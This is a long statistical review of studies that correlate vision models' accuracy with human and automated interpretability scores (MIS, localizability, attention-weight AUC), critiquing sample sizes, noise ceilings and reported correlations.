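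Using separate data for the two scores removes only the errors they would share through that data. If the scores use different answers to the same questions, for example, a badly worded question still distorts both. Researchers who are worried about the questions have to split those too, which they can do when they compare models but not when they compare individual questions.

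## From nine vision models to 835: a null that became a negative correlation

In 2023, a comparison of nine image classifiers found no relation between their accuracy and how well people understood their internal units from example photographs. A year later, two of the same researchers compared 835 classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower interpretability scores. The larger comparison had much more statistical power, but it also calculated interpretability with a formula instead of testing people. Either change could explain the new result.

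### The nine-model study

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand single *units*, which are small parts of a network, such as a filter that responds wherever a certain pattern appears in an image. It used the two-choice test that Colin and colleagues later checked for elimination. Participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images as examples, then chose between two new images, one from each extreme. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

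The models ranged from GoogLeNet, an older network with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent one with 89 million. For each model, the researchers drew 84 units at random and recruited 63 people, who answered 40 questions each. That makes 2,520 answers per model, or 30 per unit. They ran the experiment once with photographs as the examples and once with synthetic images, which an algorithm had optimized to activate the unit.

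With photographs, people answered about 80% of the questions correctly. The scores did not depend on the models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, although accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. With synthetic images, people did worse, and the scores declined as the models' accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude in the main text that there were no "practically relevant" differences between the models, but in the abstract they describe "modern models sacrificing interpretability for accuracy".

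The models varied widely in accuracy, so range restriction in performance is unlikely to explain the null result with photographs. The small number of models is a more likely explanation. With nine models, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.66 to 0.66, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

The decline with synthetic images is also weak evidence. It is based on seven models, because the researchers found no satisfactory way to generate such images for the two vision transformers. With seven models, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.75 to be significant, and the paper gives no coefficient. Earlier researchers also developed the image-generating technique mostly on GoogLeNet, one of the less accurate models. Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the two most important settings separately for each unit but kept the other design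 choices. If those choices still work better on GoogLeNet than on the other models, they could produce part of the decline.

### How noisy the human scores were

A unit's score is based on only 30 answers. If people's true success rate for a unit is 0.8, chance alone gives the score a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 30 = 0.0053. The follow-up study, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), estimated the effect of this noise by simulation. The simulation treated each unit's score as its true rate, drew 30 random answers at that rate, and correlated the resulting scores with the true rates. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.82. This is a noise ceiling, and its square, about 0.67, is the reliability of a single unit's score.

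The estimate is rough. The simulation starts from observed scores, which already contain noise, so it exaggerates the real differences between units. It also treats all 30 answers as independent, although three people answered each set of images and an unusually confusing set would mislead all three. But the automated score in the 2024 study correlated with the human scores at 0.80. Unless the two scores shared errors, so high a correlation would be very unlikely if the human scores' reliability were much below 0.80² = 0.64.

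With a reliability of 0.67, noise makes up a third of the variance between units. The total variance is then about 0.0053 / 0.33 = 0.016, and the standard deviation is 0.127. The mean of 84 units has a standard error of

0.127 / √84 = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. (A pilot study found a standard deviation of 0.15 between units, which would give 1.6 points.) Different people judged each model, so differences in skill between the groups probably add a little more.

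Most of this error comes from the choice of units. Even with unlimited answers about the same 84 units, the standard error would be about 1.1 points. If the researchers had spread their 2,520 answers over 840 units, with three answers each, it would have been about 0.9. Colin and colleagues found the same pattern in a pilot with 80 units of one model. The estimated model score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points when they used all the data for 30 of the units, and 2.8 points when they used all 80 units but only three answers about a single image for each.

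The difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.0 points, which explains why few pairs of models differed significantly. For example, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 83% and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 scored 80%, so the 95% interval for their difference runs from about −1 to 7 points. Before the main experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues had decided that a difference of 10 points would matter. The whole interval lies below that, which supports the conclusion about practical relevance, at least for this pair.

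A correlation with accuracy is harder to measure, because it depends on small differences among all the models. The model averages have a reliability of 0.34 if the nine true scores have a standard deviation of one point, and 0.82 if it is three points. The researchers planned the study to detect a 10-point gap between two models, and with nine models scoring so similarly, the study could easily miss a moderate trend.

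### Replacing people with a similarity score

Asking people about every unit of GoogLeNet alone would have cost around $25,000. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore automated the two-choice task with the *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS), which relies on DreamSim, a program trained to match people's judgments of how similar two images look.

Call the new images q⁺ (strongly activating) and q⁻ (weakly activating), and the two sets of nine examples E⁺ and E⁻. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between one new image and one set of examples. The method compares how much more each new image resembles the strongly activating examples than the weakly activating ones:

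D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

The larger D is, the easier the choice should be. A logistic function turns it into a probability of answering correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αD))

A unit's MIS is the average of p over 20 such questions. The researchers fitted only the constant α to human answers, using 5% of the units that people had scored.

The paper gives α as 0.16, which can't be right if the formula multiplies D by α. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so D is at most 4 and p could not exceed about 0.65, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99. The software presumably divides D by 0.16. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strongly activating examples and 0.2 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has 0.2 and 0.3. Then D = 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4/0.16)) = 0.92.

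Across single units, the MIS and the human scores correlated at 0.80, close to the ceiling of 0.82. The researchers also tested the MIS on units that nobody had judged before, picking the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The 236 people who took the two-choice test on these units found the high-scoring ones much easier than random units and the low-scoring ones harder. The correlation was 0.85, though selecting extreme units tends to raise a correlation. These results are good evidence that the MIS predicts how people do on this task.

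The correlation across model averages was 0.98, but it was computed over 14 experimental conditions for nine models, because the 2023 study had tested two of the models in several settings. People's scores for those two models dropped sharply when the new images activated the unit less strongly. The extra conditions therefore widen the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

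Another sign of this is that LPIPS, an older similarity measure, also reached 0.98 across conditions, but only about 0.5 across single units. Averaging over units would remove much of its random error. Because a mediocre measure of single units can reach the same correlation across conditions as a good one, that correlation is little evidence of whether the MIS orders similar models correctly.

### The result for 835 models

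The automated score let Zimmermann and colleagues measure more than 70 million units in 835 models, nearly all from a public software library. They scored every unit in the layers they studied, so the choice of units no longer added error. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest.

The published paper reports the correlation with ImageNet accuracy as −0.54 in the figure and −0.5 in the text. The corresponding rank correlations are −0.59 and −0.55. These differences are too small to affect the conclusion that the correlation is negative. With 835 independent models, the 95% interval around −0.54 runs from −0.59 to −0.49.

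The models aren't independent, however. The library contains many variants of the same designs, including more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50. Similar models tend to have similar accuracy and similar scores, so the effective sample size is smaller than 835. If it were only 50, the interval would run from −0.71 to −0.31. The interval would exclude zero even with an effective sample size of about 15, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the negative correlation.

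The earlier null result is compatible with the later negative correlation. Suppose the true correlation is −0.54 and the true scores of the nine models have a standard deviation of two points, which roughly fits the range among the 835. Noise in the human scores would then weaken the expected correlation to about −0.44, and only about one in five studies with nine models would find a significant result.

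The relation is also modest in practical terms. A correlation of −0.54 means accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variance in the models' scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, a model whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.01 below average. The scores of all 835 models span only slightly more than the 10 points that the researchers had earlier called practically relevant.

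Someone choosing a model could also gain 12 points of accuracy and lose only 0.007 in MIS. GoogLeNet has an accuracy of 69.2% and an MIS of 0.908, while one version of ResNet-50 has 81.2% and 0.901.

The correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself lowers the score. Newer, more accurate models often have different designs, and the MIS varies by layer type. Convolutional and linear layers mostly score higher than normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Much of the difference between models comes from their worst units. The top units score around 0.95 in almost every model, but some models have a large group of units barely above 0.5. A design that produces many such units would lower a model's average whatever its accuracy. Correlations within families of similar models would help separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of design, but the paper doesn't report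 them.

### One network during training

Following a single network through training keeps the design fixed. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the MIS after each one. The untrained network scored above 0.5. The score peaked at around 0.93 after the first epoch, then fell while accuracy rose.

This shows that the score can fall as accuracy rises even when the design stays the same. It provides only one independent data point for claims about training in general, not 100, because each epoch starts from the network that the previous one produced. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

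The researchers suggest that a network first learns simple features, such as colors and basic shapes, because these quickly improve its guesses. A blue image, for example, is more likely to show a fish. Later in training, more complex features that are harder for people to understand replace the simple ones. Example images from several units whose scores fell sharply fit this account.

If the account is right, the units become harder to understand. But the MIS could also fall because it underestimates how interpretable complex features are. It is high when the images that activate a unit look alike, which is nearly always true of a color detector. A unit that responds to anything people can sit on would activate for images that look quite different from each other. It might get a low score for that reason, even if a person could recognize what the images have in common.

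Some evidence suggests that similarity scores can fail in this way. An earlier version that used LPIPS, described in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), agreed with people on the early layers of ResNet-50 but was less accurate for later layers, where features are usually more complex. The MIS uses a better similarity measure and does well on units from fully trained networks, so it may have less of this problem. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) found that, beyond a modest level of accuracy, better classifiers had internal representations that matched people's similarity judgments less well, with a correlation of −0.84. Units in accurate models may therefore group images that look less alike to people, which would lower the MIS even if people could still work out what the images have in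 common.

The untrained network's units respond mainly to color, so people may well be able to predict their responses even though the network has learned nothing. A high score on a test of prediction shows that a unit's response is predictable, which is only part of understanding what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem for language models. Human tests of the same ResNet-50 after epoch 1 and epoch 100 could show whether people also find its units harder to predict as training goes on.

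### Right answers by elimination

Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and found that people can answer by elimination. Without informative examples, people answered 60.0% of 2,480 questions correctly for ResNet-50 (95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% of 1,840 for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%).

These baselines differ by 6.4 points, which is twice the original gap between the two models and well beyond what chance would explain. Subtracting each baseline from the original score leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, so the ranking reverses. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from the task cannot be compared across models.

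The reversal itself is less certain. Once the errors in all four percentages are included, ViT-B/32's lead of about 3.4 points has an interval from roughly −1.5 to 8. It also depends on the method of correction. Suppose people understand a unit with probability k and always answer correctly when they do, and otherwise succeed at the baseline rate b. Then

score = k + (1 − k) × b

which gives k = (score − b) / (1 − b). For ResNet-50, k is (0.83 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.575. For ViT-B/32, it is (0.80 − 0.536) / 0.464 = 0.569. By this method the two models are practically tied, and the difference in baselines accounts for nearly all of the original three-point gap.

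The MIS can benefit from elimination too. Rearranging the terms of D gives

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The first bracket measures how much more the right answer looks like the strongly activating examples than the wrong answer does. The second measures how much more the wrong answer looks like the weakly activating examples, which allows the right answer to be chosen by elimination. In the earlier numerical example, the brackets are 0.3 and 0.1. If the strongly activating examples carried no information, the first bracket would be zero and the score would still be 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1/0.16)) = 0.65.

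The human scores and the MIS share this error, so close agreement between them cannot rule it out. If elimination tends to be easier in less accurate models, it could produce some or all of the negative correlation. If it tends to be easier in more accurate models, the true relation is even more negative than −0.54. Colin and colleagues tested only two models, which is too few to tell. Running the same control on a few dozen models of varying accuracy would show the effect's size and direction.

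### What the larger sample settles

The 835 models establish that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tend to have a lower MIS. Whether people would also do worse on the two-choice task with those models depends on how well the MIS tracks human scores across them. Three correlations among the same three quantities constrain each other. If the MIS correlates with human scores at a and with accuracy at c, the correlation between human scores and accuracy must lie between

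a × c − √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)) and a × c + √((1 − a²)(1 − c²))

The table uses c = −0.54 and assumes human scores without noise.

| Correlation between MIS and human scores across models | Possible correlation between human scores and accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.70 to −0.36 |
| 0.90 | −0.85 to −0.12 |
| 0.80 | −0.94 to 0.07 |
| 0.60 | −1.00 to 0.35 |

If the agreement is above about 0.84, the human correlation has to be negative. The reported agreement of 0.98 is far above that, but it comes from 14 conditions with a wide range of scores, and its 95% interval runs from 0.94 to 0.99. If the human scores in those conditions have a standard deviation of 0.08, a correlation of 0.94 leaves a scatter of 0.028 around the trend, which is larger than the typical difference of about 0.02 between the 835 models. Noise in the human scores explains part of that scatter, so the agreement among ordinary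 models may still be high. A negative correlation for people is therefore likely but unproven.

A decline on this task would not show whether people understand accurate models less well in other ways. Network Dissection, an older automated method, gives a different ranking. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared the image regions where a unit is active with regions that people labeled with about 1,200 concepts, such as colors, textures and objects. A unit counts as a detector if its regions overlap enough with those of a concept, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

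By this count, ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. That order largely follows the networks' accuracy, so the relation is positive. GoogLeNet, which has the highest MIS, comes fourth. Network Dissection counts how many different concepts from its list a layer detects, while the MIS averages how predictable the units are. Five networks are too few to establish a trend, but the sign of the correlation may depend on which of these properties a researcher calls interpretability, and testing more models would not settle that choice.

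## Six vision transformers and the claim that capability and interpretability are unrelated

The two-choice test lets people find the right answer by elimination, which helps them more with some models than with others. Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that offer no wrong answer to eliminate and used them to compare six vision transformers. They found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any of three benchmarks and concluded that the properties behind the two are "largely orthogonal", or mostly unrelated.

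Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labeled images (supervised training). The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

### Clicking and describing

For each model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a late layer, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. They picked a varied set of ImageNet photographs and kept the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each one. Many photographs shared features, so this left between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

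In each trial, a participant sees three explanations of one feature: a synthetic image that activates it strongly, nine photographs that do the same, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature responds. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the response changes.

In the clicking task, the participant also gets a new photograph and clicks where they expect the feature to respond. If the explanation suggests the lamps of a traffic light, they would click on a lamp. Let p be the share of pixels in the new photograph's heatmap with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the heatmap's average. Then

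score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

With m = 0.6, a click at p = 0.9 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.875. A model's *localizability* is its median score.

Random clicking should score an average of 0.5 for every feature, but with this formula it does so only when m is 0.5. A random click is equally likely to land at any value of p, so its average score is 0.75 − 0.5 × m, or 0.45 in the example. Heatmaps with one small bright spot tend to have a high m, so chance performance still varies somewhat between features, and possibly between models.

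In the description task, the participant writes a short sentence about what the feature represents. The researchers score the result, which they call *semanticity*, in two ways. *Plausibility* is how closely the sentence matches the places where the feature responds most, measured with a version of CLIP that compares text with small crops of the nine photographs. For one feature, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 on the crops and "stingray" scored 0.261, but both scored 0.312 on whole photographs. *Agreement* is how similar people's descriptions of the same feature are.

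The analysis covers 377 people and 13,400 responses, of which 4,470 are descriptions and roughly 8,900 are clicks. The table adds each model's ImageNet accuracy from a short companion paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 0.274 | 78.2% |
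| ViT-B | 86.0% | 0.273 | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 0.259 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 0.260 | 83.9% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 0.266 | 78.2% |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 0.253 | 80.0% |

The researchers correlated all three interpretability scores with ImageNet accuracy and with performance on segmentation (labeling every pixel with its kind of object) and perceptual grouping (telling which parts of an image belong to the same object). The next table gives their correlations, with approximate 95% intervals from Fisher's formula.

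| Benchmark | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.48 (−0.93 to 0.54) | −0.60 (−0.95 to 0.41) | −0.48 (−0.93 to 0.54) |
| Segmentation | −0.54 (−0.94 to 0.48) | −0.77 (−0.97 to 0.11) | −0.69 (−0.96 to 0.28) |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 (−0.77 to 0.85) | 0.09 (−0.78 to 0.84) | −0.12 (−0.85 to 0.77) |

### Which correlation the paper reports

The paper describes these figures as Spearman rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. For six models without ties, a rank correlation is

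ρ = 1 − Σd² / 35

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The sum Σd² is always even, so the possible values lie 0.057 apart. The two closest to −0.48 are −0.43 and −0.486, which rounds to −0.49. The values −0.69, 0.12 and −0.12 are impossible too.

Ties allow rank correlations to take some other values, and ViT-S and CLIP tie on accuracy, so it is safer to recompute the correlations from the scores. ImageNet accuracy has an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of −0.48 with localizability and −0.60 with plausibility, and both values match the paper. The rank correlations are −0.75 and −0.72. The companion paper also reports the −0.48 as "r", the usual symbol for a Pearson correlation, so the main paper has almost certainly mislabeled Pearson correlations as rank correlations.

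Neither of these rank correlations is significant, since even −0.75 among six models has a p-value of around 0.1. But few readers would take −0.75 as a sign that two things are unrelated. The −0.75 is also fragile, because CLIP and DINOv3 differ by 0.1 points in localizability, and swapping their ranks would change it to −0.55.

The accuracy figures also conflict with Colin and colleagues' claim that DINOv2 matches CLIP on accuracy but scores about 8 points lower on localizability. In the companion paper, DINOv2 is 5.8 points more accurate. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are a better example, because their accuracies are nearly identical but their localizability differs by 8.6 points. Such a pair shows that accuracy doesn't determine localizability, but it could also occur if the two were negatively correlated, as long as the correlation was well short of −1.

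### What six models can show

The interval around −0.48 runs from −0.93 to 0.54. It includes both a trade-off so strong that accuracy would nearly determine interpretability and a moderate tendency for more accurate models to be easier to understand. An equivalence test would fail for any margin researchers would plausibly choose.

With six models, the study was unlikely to detect a correlation unless it was very strong. If the true correlation were −0.5, about one in six studies of this size would produce a significant result. For an 80% chance of significance, the true correlation would have to be about 0.92 or −0.92.

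The correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy depends heavily on which single model is dropped. It is −0.17 without DINOv2 and −0.71 without DINOv3.

The estimates for ImageNet and segmentation are all negative, and most are far from zero. They come from the same six models, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence for a trade-off. Still, −0.48 is close to the −0.54 that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found with an automated score for 835 classifiers. The six-model result doesn't contradict theirs, but it isn't a replication because the study measured interpretability differently.

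Range restriction may have weakened the correlation. ImageNet accuracy ran from 78.2% to 84.0%, compared with about 60% to 85% in the earlier study of nine models. If accuracy varied u times as much in a wider set of models, with the same slope and the same scatter around it, the correlation would become

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

For r = −0.48 and u = 2, the corrected correlation is −0.74. Nobody knows whether the slope would stay the same, but the calculation shows that a correlation among similarly accurate models can't be used as an estimate of the correlation among models in general.

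### How noisy the scores are

There are enough responses that one kind of noise, the random variation among them, is mostly not a problem. The researchers compared the models' click scores with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the responses together and tests whether some models' ranks are higher than others'. The test statistic, H, was 118.4, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The variation between models was therefore about 24 times what random variation among clicks would produce, which implies a reliability of about 1 − 1/24 = 0.96 for the model scores. For plausibility, the same calculation gives 0.98.

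This treats all clicks as independent, but they came from 228 people, who made about 39 clicks each, with about 40 people per model. A model could therefore score higher because its participants happened to be more skilled. If differences between people accounted for 5% of the variance among clicks, the reliability would be about 0.88.

These estimates also leave out any noise that comes from how the researchers produced the heatmaps and the features. They checked both.

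They scored the same clicks again using heatmaps from HSIC, another method that perturbs parts of the image. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.714 (this one is a possible value for six models). The claim that people can predict where a feature responds doesn't specify a heatmap method, so by Li and Ni's rule the choice of method counts as noise. Switching to the HSIC scores changes the correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy from −0.48 to −0.15.

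The 0.714 is only a partial estimate of reliability, because both scores used the same people, features, photographs and clicks. Luck in any of these affects both scores and makes them agree more than scores from two separate studies would. But if HSIC is less accurate than RISE, the agreement understates how reliable the RISE scores are. The figure is also very uncertain, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.97.

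An SAE retrained from a different random starting point can learn different features. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model and found close matches for 84% of DINOv2's original features, but for only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. When they kept only the matched features, no model's localizability changed by more than 3.3 points. The correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy would then be −0.49. This is reassuring, but nobody judged the second SAEs' own features, so we can't tell from this check how much the scores would change if the whole procedure were repeated.

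The researchers tested many features a few times each because their pilot study, with 80 units of DINOv2, had favored that over repeated trials on fewer units. In the pilot, scores based on 60 of the units stayed within about 0.6 points of the score for all 80. This understates the error to expect from a new sample, because the 60 units were three quarters of the 80 they were compared with. The pilot's figures imply a standard deviation of about 9.8 points across units, so a new sample of 60 would have a standard error of 9.8 / √60, or about 1.3 points. Testing many features a few times each was still the right choice for estimating one model's score.

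Correcting for noise changes little. If localizability has a reliability of 0.714 and we treat accuracy as noise-free, the correlation becomes −0.48 / √0.714 = −0.57. If the reliability were only 0.4, it would be −0.76. Neither correction changes the p-value. Even if the scores were perfectly reliable, the interval would still run from −0.93 to 0.54, so the small number of models is the larger problem.

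### The correlations that were significant

The researchers have a reasonable reply to doubts about their data, which is that scores consisting mostly of noise would be unlikely to correlate as strongly as these do. The three interpretability scores correlate with each other at 0.80 to 0.84 across models, even though clicking and writing are very different tasks. The scores show no significant relation to performance, but they correlate strongly with *locality*, which is how tightly a feature's response is concentrated in one part of the image. Those correlations are 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement.

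Locality uses a formula by Patrik Hoyer. For a heatmap with n pixels,

locality = (√n − sum of values / √(sum of squared values)) / (√n − 1)

It is 0 when all pixels have the same value and 1 when a single pixel has all the activity. If 10 of 100 pixels are equally active and the rest are zero, it is (10 − 10/√10) / 9 = 0.76.

However, both locality and localizability rely on RISE heatmaps. If RISE works poorly on a model, the heatmaps may be blurred, which lowers locality, and may also highlight the wrong places, so that good clicks score lower. This shared error could inflate the 0.91 correlation. The objection is weaker for the correlations with the description scores, though the participants who wrote the descriptions had also seen the heatmaps.

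The paper reports 33 correlations between the three interpretability scores and properties of the same six models, and seven have a p-value below 0.05. If all the true correlations were zero, we would expect one or two. But the three scores are so similar that the tests overlap heavily, so seven significant results are weaker evidence than they would be in separate studies. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, lowers it to 0.0015. Only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility passes. An exact rank test could not pass with six models, because even a perfect match in order has a p-value of 0.0028.

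Three of the seven concern how well a model matches people's broad sense of similarity, for example that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. The paper gives correlations of 0.84 for localizability and 0.85 for the two description scores. The first two both fall to 0.77 when recomputed as rank correlations, with a p-value of about 0.10, so they are no longer significant. The evidence that matching people's sense of similarity predicts interpretability is therefore no firmer than the evidence for a trade-off with accuracy.

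Colin and colleagues acknowledge that having only six models limits statistical power and makes it hard to separate properties that vary together. They add that almost all the models are the same size, that other properties such as training data might matter, and that an external model is an imperfect judge of descriptions. These limits apply to all of the paper's correlations across models, yet they still write in the discussion that capability and interpretability "are uncorrelated". The data show only that the study didn't detect a correlation.

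They make a stronger case that researchers should test how well people understand a model. In a later position paper, *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), they write that this can "only be measured, not inferred". For example, participants in their own data felt most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and the second-lowest plausibility.

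### The lead of the supervised models

The paper's other main claim is that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised ones. This claim compares averages, so the thousands of responses help much more. ViT-B had higher localizability than each foundation model (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The researchers also scored the descriptions with six other models in place of CLIP, and the two supervised models scored highest every time.

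The responses show that people did better with ViT-B's features than with those of these four foundation models. To test whether supervised training is the reason in general, the unit of analysis must again be the model. If training made no difference, the two supervised models would still take the top two places out of six one time in 15, a probability of 0.07. So even if both supervised models outscored all four foundation models, the result wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the five models of ViT-B's size is supervised, and it would come first by chance one time in five.

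ViT-S adds little support because its localizability is only 0.6 points above CLIP's, and with the HSIC heatmaps it drops to fourth place, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. In the first version of the paper, Colin and colleagues wrote that every foundation model fell below the supervised baselines. In the October 2026 version, they limit the claim to supervised models of the same size, which fits the data better.

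Other scores don't consistently favor supervised models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using three SAE designs and three image collections. One score measures the similarity between images that activate the same feature, and the supervised model came first on it in all nine combinations of SAE design and image collection. For another score, a language model describes a feature and then predicts its activations from the description. The supervised model came last on that score in six of the nine combinations.

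Neither result is conclusive. Chiaburu and colleagues measured image similarity with a different network for each model, which makes those scores hard to compare. They checked the description-based score against people's results for only two features, and found a correlation of 0.62 across 14 images. But the disagreement between the two scores shows that the ranking of training methods can depend on which score is used.

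The result can also depend on which models researchers choose. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes 61 language models that researchers trained to show particular quirks, using seven training methods and two base architectures. Some methods produced models much easier to interpret than others, but the ranking of the methods rarely carried over to another architecture or family of quirks.

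### How many models would be enough

Researchers can choose the precision they need before they collect data. Moinester and Gottfried, in *Sample size estimation for correlations with pre-specified confidence interval*, treat this kind of planning problem. Suppose the aim is to show that the true correlation lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and that the observed correlation turns out to be exactly zero, the most favorable result. Fisher's formula gives

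N = 3 + (1.96 / artanh(0.3))² = 43.1

so the study needs 44 models. If the interpretability score has a reliability of 0.714, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.714 = 0.25, and the number rises to 61. The table shows other margins and a lower reliability, always with a noise-free performance score.

| Bound on the true correlation | Reliability 1 | Reliability 0.714 | Reliability 0.4 |
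|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 16 | 22 | 39 |
| ±0.3 | 44 | 61 | 108 |
| ±0.2 | 97 | 135 | 241 |
| ±0.1 | 385 | 539 | 961 |

If the true correlation is about −0.48, as observed here, 44 models would probably be enough to detect it. With that many models, an observed −0.48 would have an interval from −0.68 to −0.21.

Psychologists who studied how much data a correlation needs to stabilize arrived at larger numbers. *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) describes a correlation between two questionnaire scales that was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274. In the paper's simulations, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.5 needed 143 data points to have an 80% chance of staying within about 0.1 of the true value as more data were added. In typical cases the number was close to 250. For correlations corrected for measurement error, *At what sample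 size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019) puts it near 490. These standards are strict, but even the smallest number in the 2013 results, for a true correlation of 0.7, is 20 data points.

All these calculations assume independent data points, so 61 variants of a few designs would count as fewer than 61 points. The choice of models also determines what the correlation measures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) studied two families of language models designed to be interpretable and found that all four interpretability measures improved as training compute grew. A correlation near zero across unrelated designs would not rule out a strong relation within each family.

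Testing more models doesn't necessarily require more participants. If the researchers had spread their 8,900 clicks over 61 models, each model would have received about 146. With that many clicks, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the reliability of 0.96 would fall to 0.69, close to the 0.714 assumed above. If people differ in skill as much as in the earlier example, the predicted reliability is only 0.42, but the researchers could avoid most of that further drop by having each participant judge features from many models instead of one.

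## Using accuracy to screen for good explanations: attention weights and feature rankings

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the most accurate one. If more accurate models also had better explanations, developers would get good explanations without screening for them separately. A 2022 study of attention weights and a 2025 study of feature rankings both found that accuracy is a poor guide to explanation quality. But many of their comparisons were between models of nearly equal accuracy, where the correlation would be weak even if accuracy and explanation quality were related overall.

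### Attention weights with a known right answer

Some networks classify a collection of items as a whole, such as the thousands of small patches in a microscope image of a tumor. An attention layer gives each item a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network bases its decision on the weighted average. Researchers often treat the weights as an explanation, assuming that the items with the largest weights matter most. This assumption is hard to check on real images because usually nobody has labeled the individual patches.

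Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, built artificial collections of 250 items, called bags, in which they knew which items were important. In the simplest of the three tasks, a bag was positive if it contained any item of one important kind. The other two tasks had two important kinds, and a bag was positive if it contained both (AND) or exactly one of them (XOR). The items were random points from Gaussian distributions, images of handwritten digits, or protein measurements from single breast cancer cells. The networks were trained only on bag labels.

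The attention score is an *AUC* (area under the curve): the probability that a randomly chosen important item has a larger weight than a randomly chosen unimportant item from the same positive bag. For example, if two important items have weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and two unimportant ones have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the important item has the larger weight in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. Weights that carry no information score 0.5.

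For each task, the researchers searched a grid of network designs and training settings, with 1,296 combinations for the Gaussian data. They trained each configuration five times, kept the five configurations with the best validation accuracy, and trained each of those 100 more times from different random starting points. For each configuration, they computed the rank correlation between validation accuracy and attention score across the 100 runs. The table gives the average over the five configurations, and the ± figures are presumably the spread among them.

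| Data | Task | Mean attention score | Runs scoring 0.65 or less | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Any | 0.75 | 5.3% | entered as 0 |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.50 ± 0.18 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0.65 ± 0.16 |
| Digits | Any | 0.80 | 1.3% | −0.03 ± 0.06 |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 12.3% | −0.01 ± 0.12 |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0.12 ± 0.24 |
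| Cells | Any | 0.76 | 6.0% | entered as 0 |
| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0.07 ± 0.12 |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0.04 ± 0.06 |

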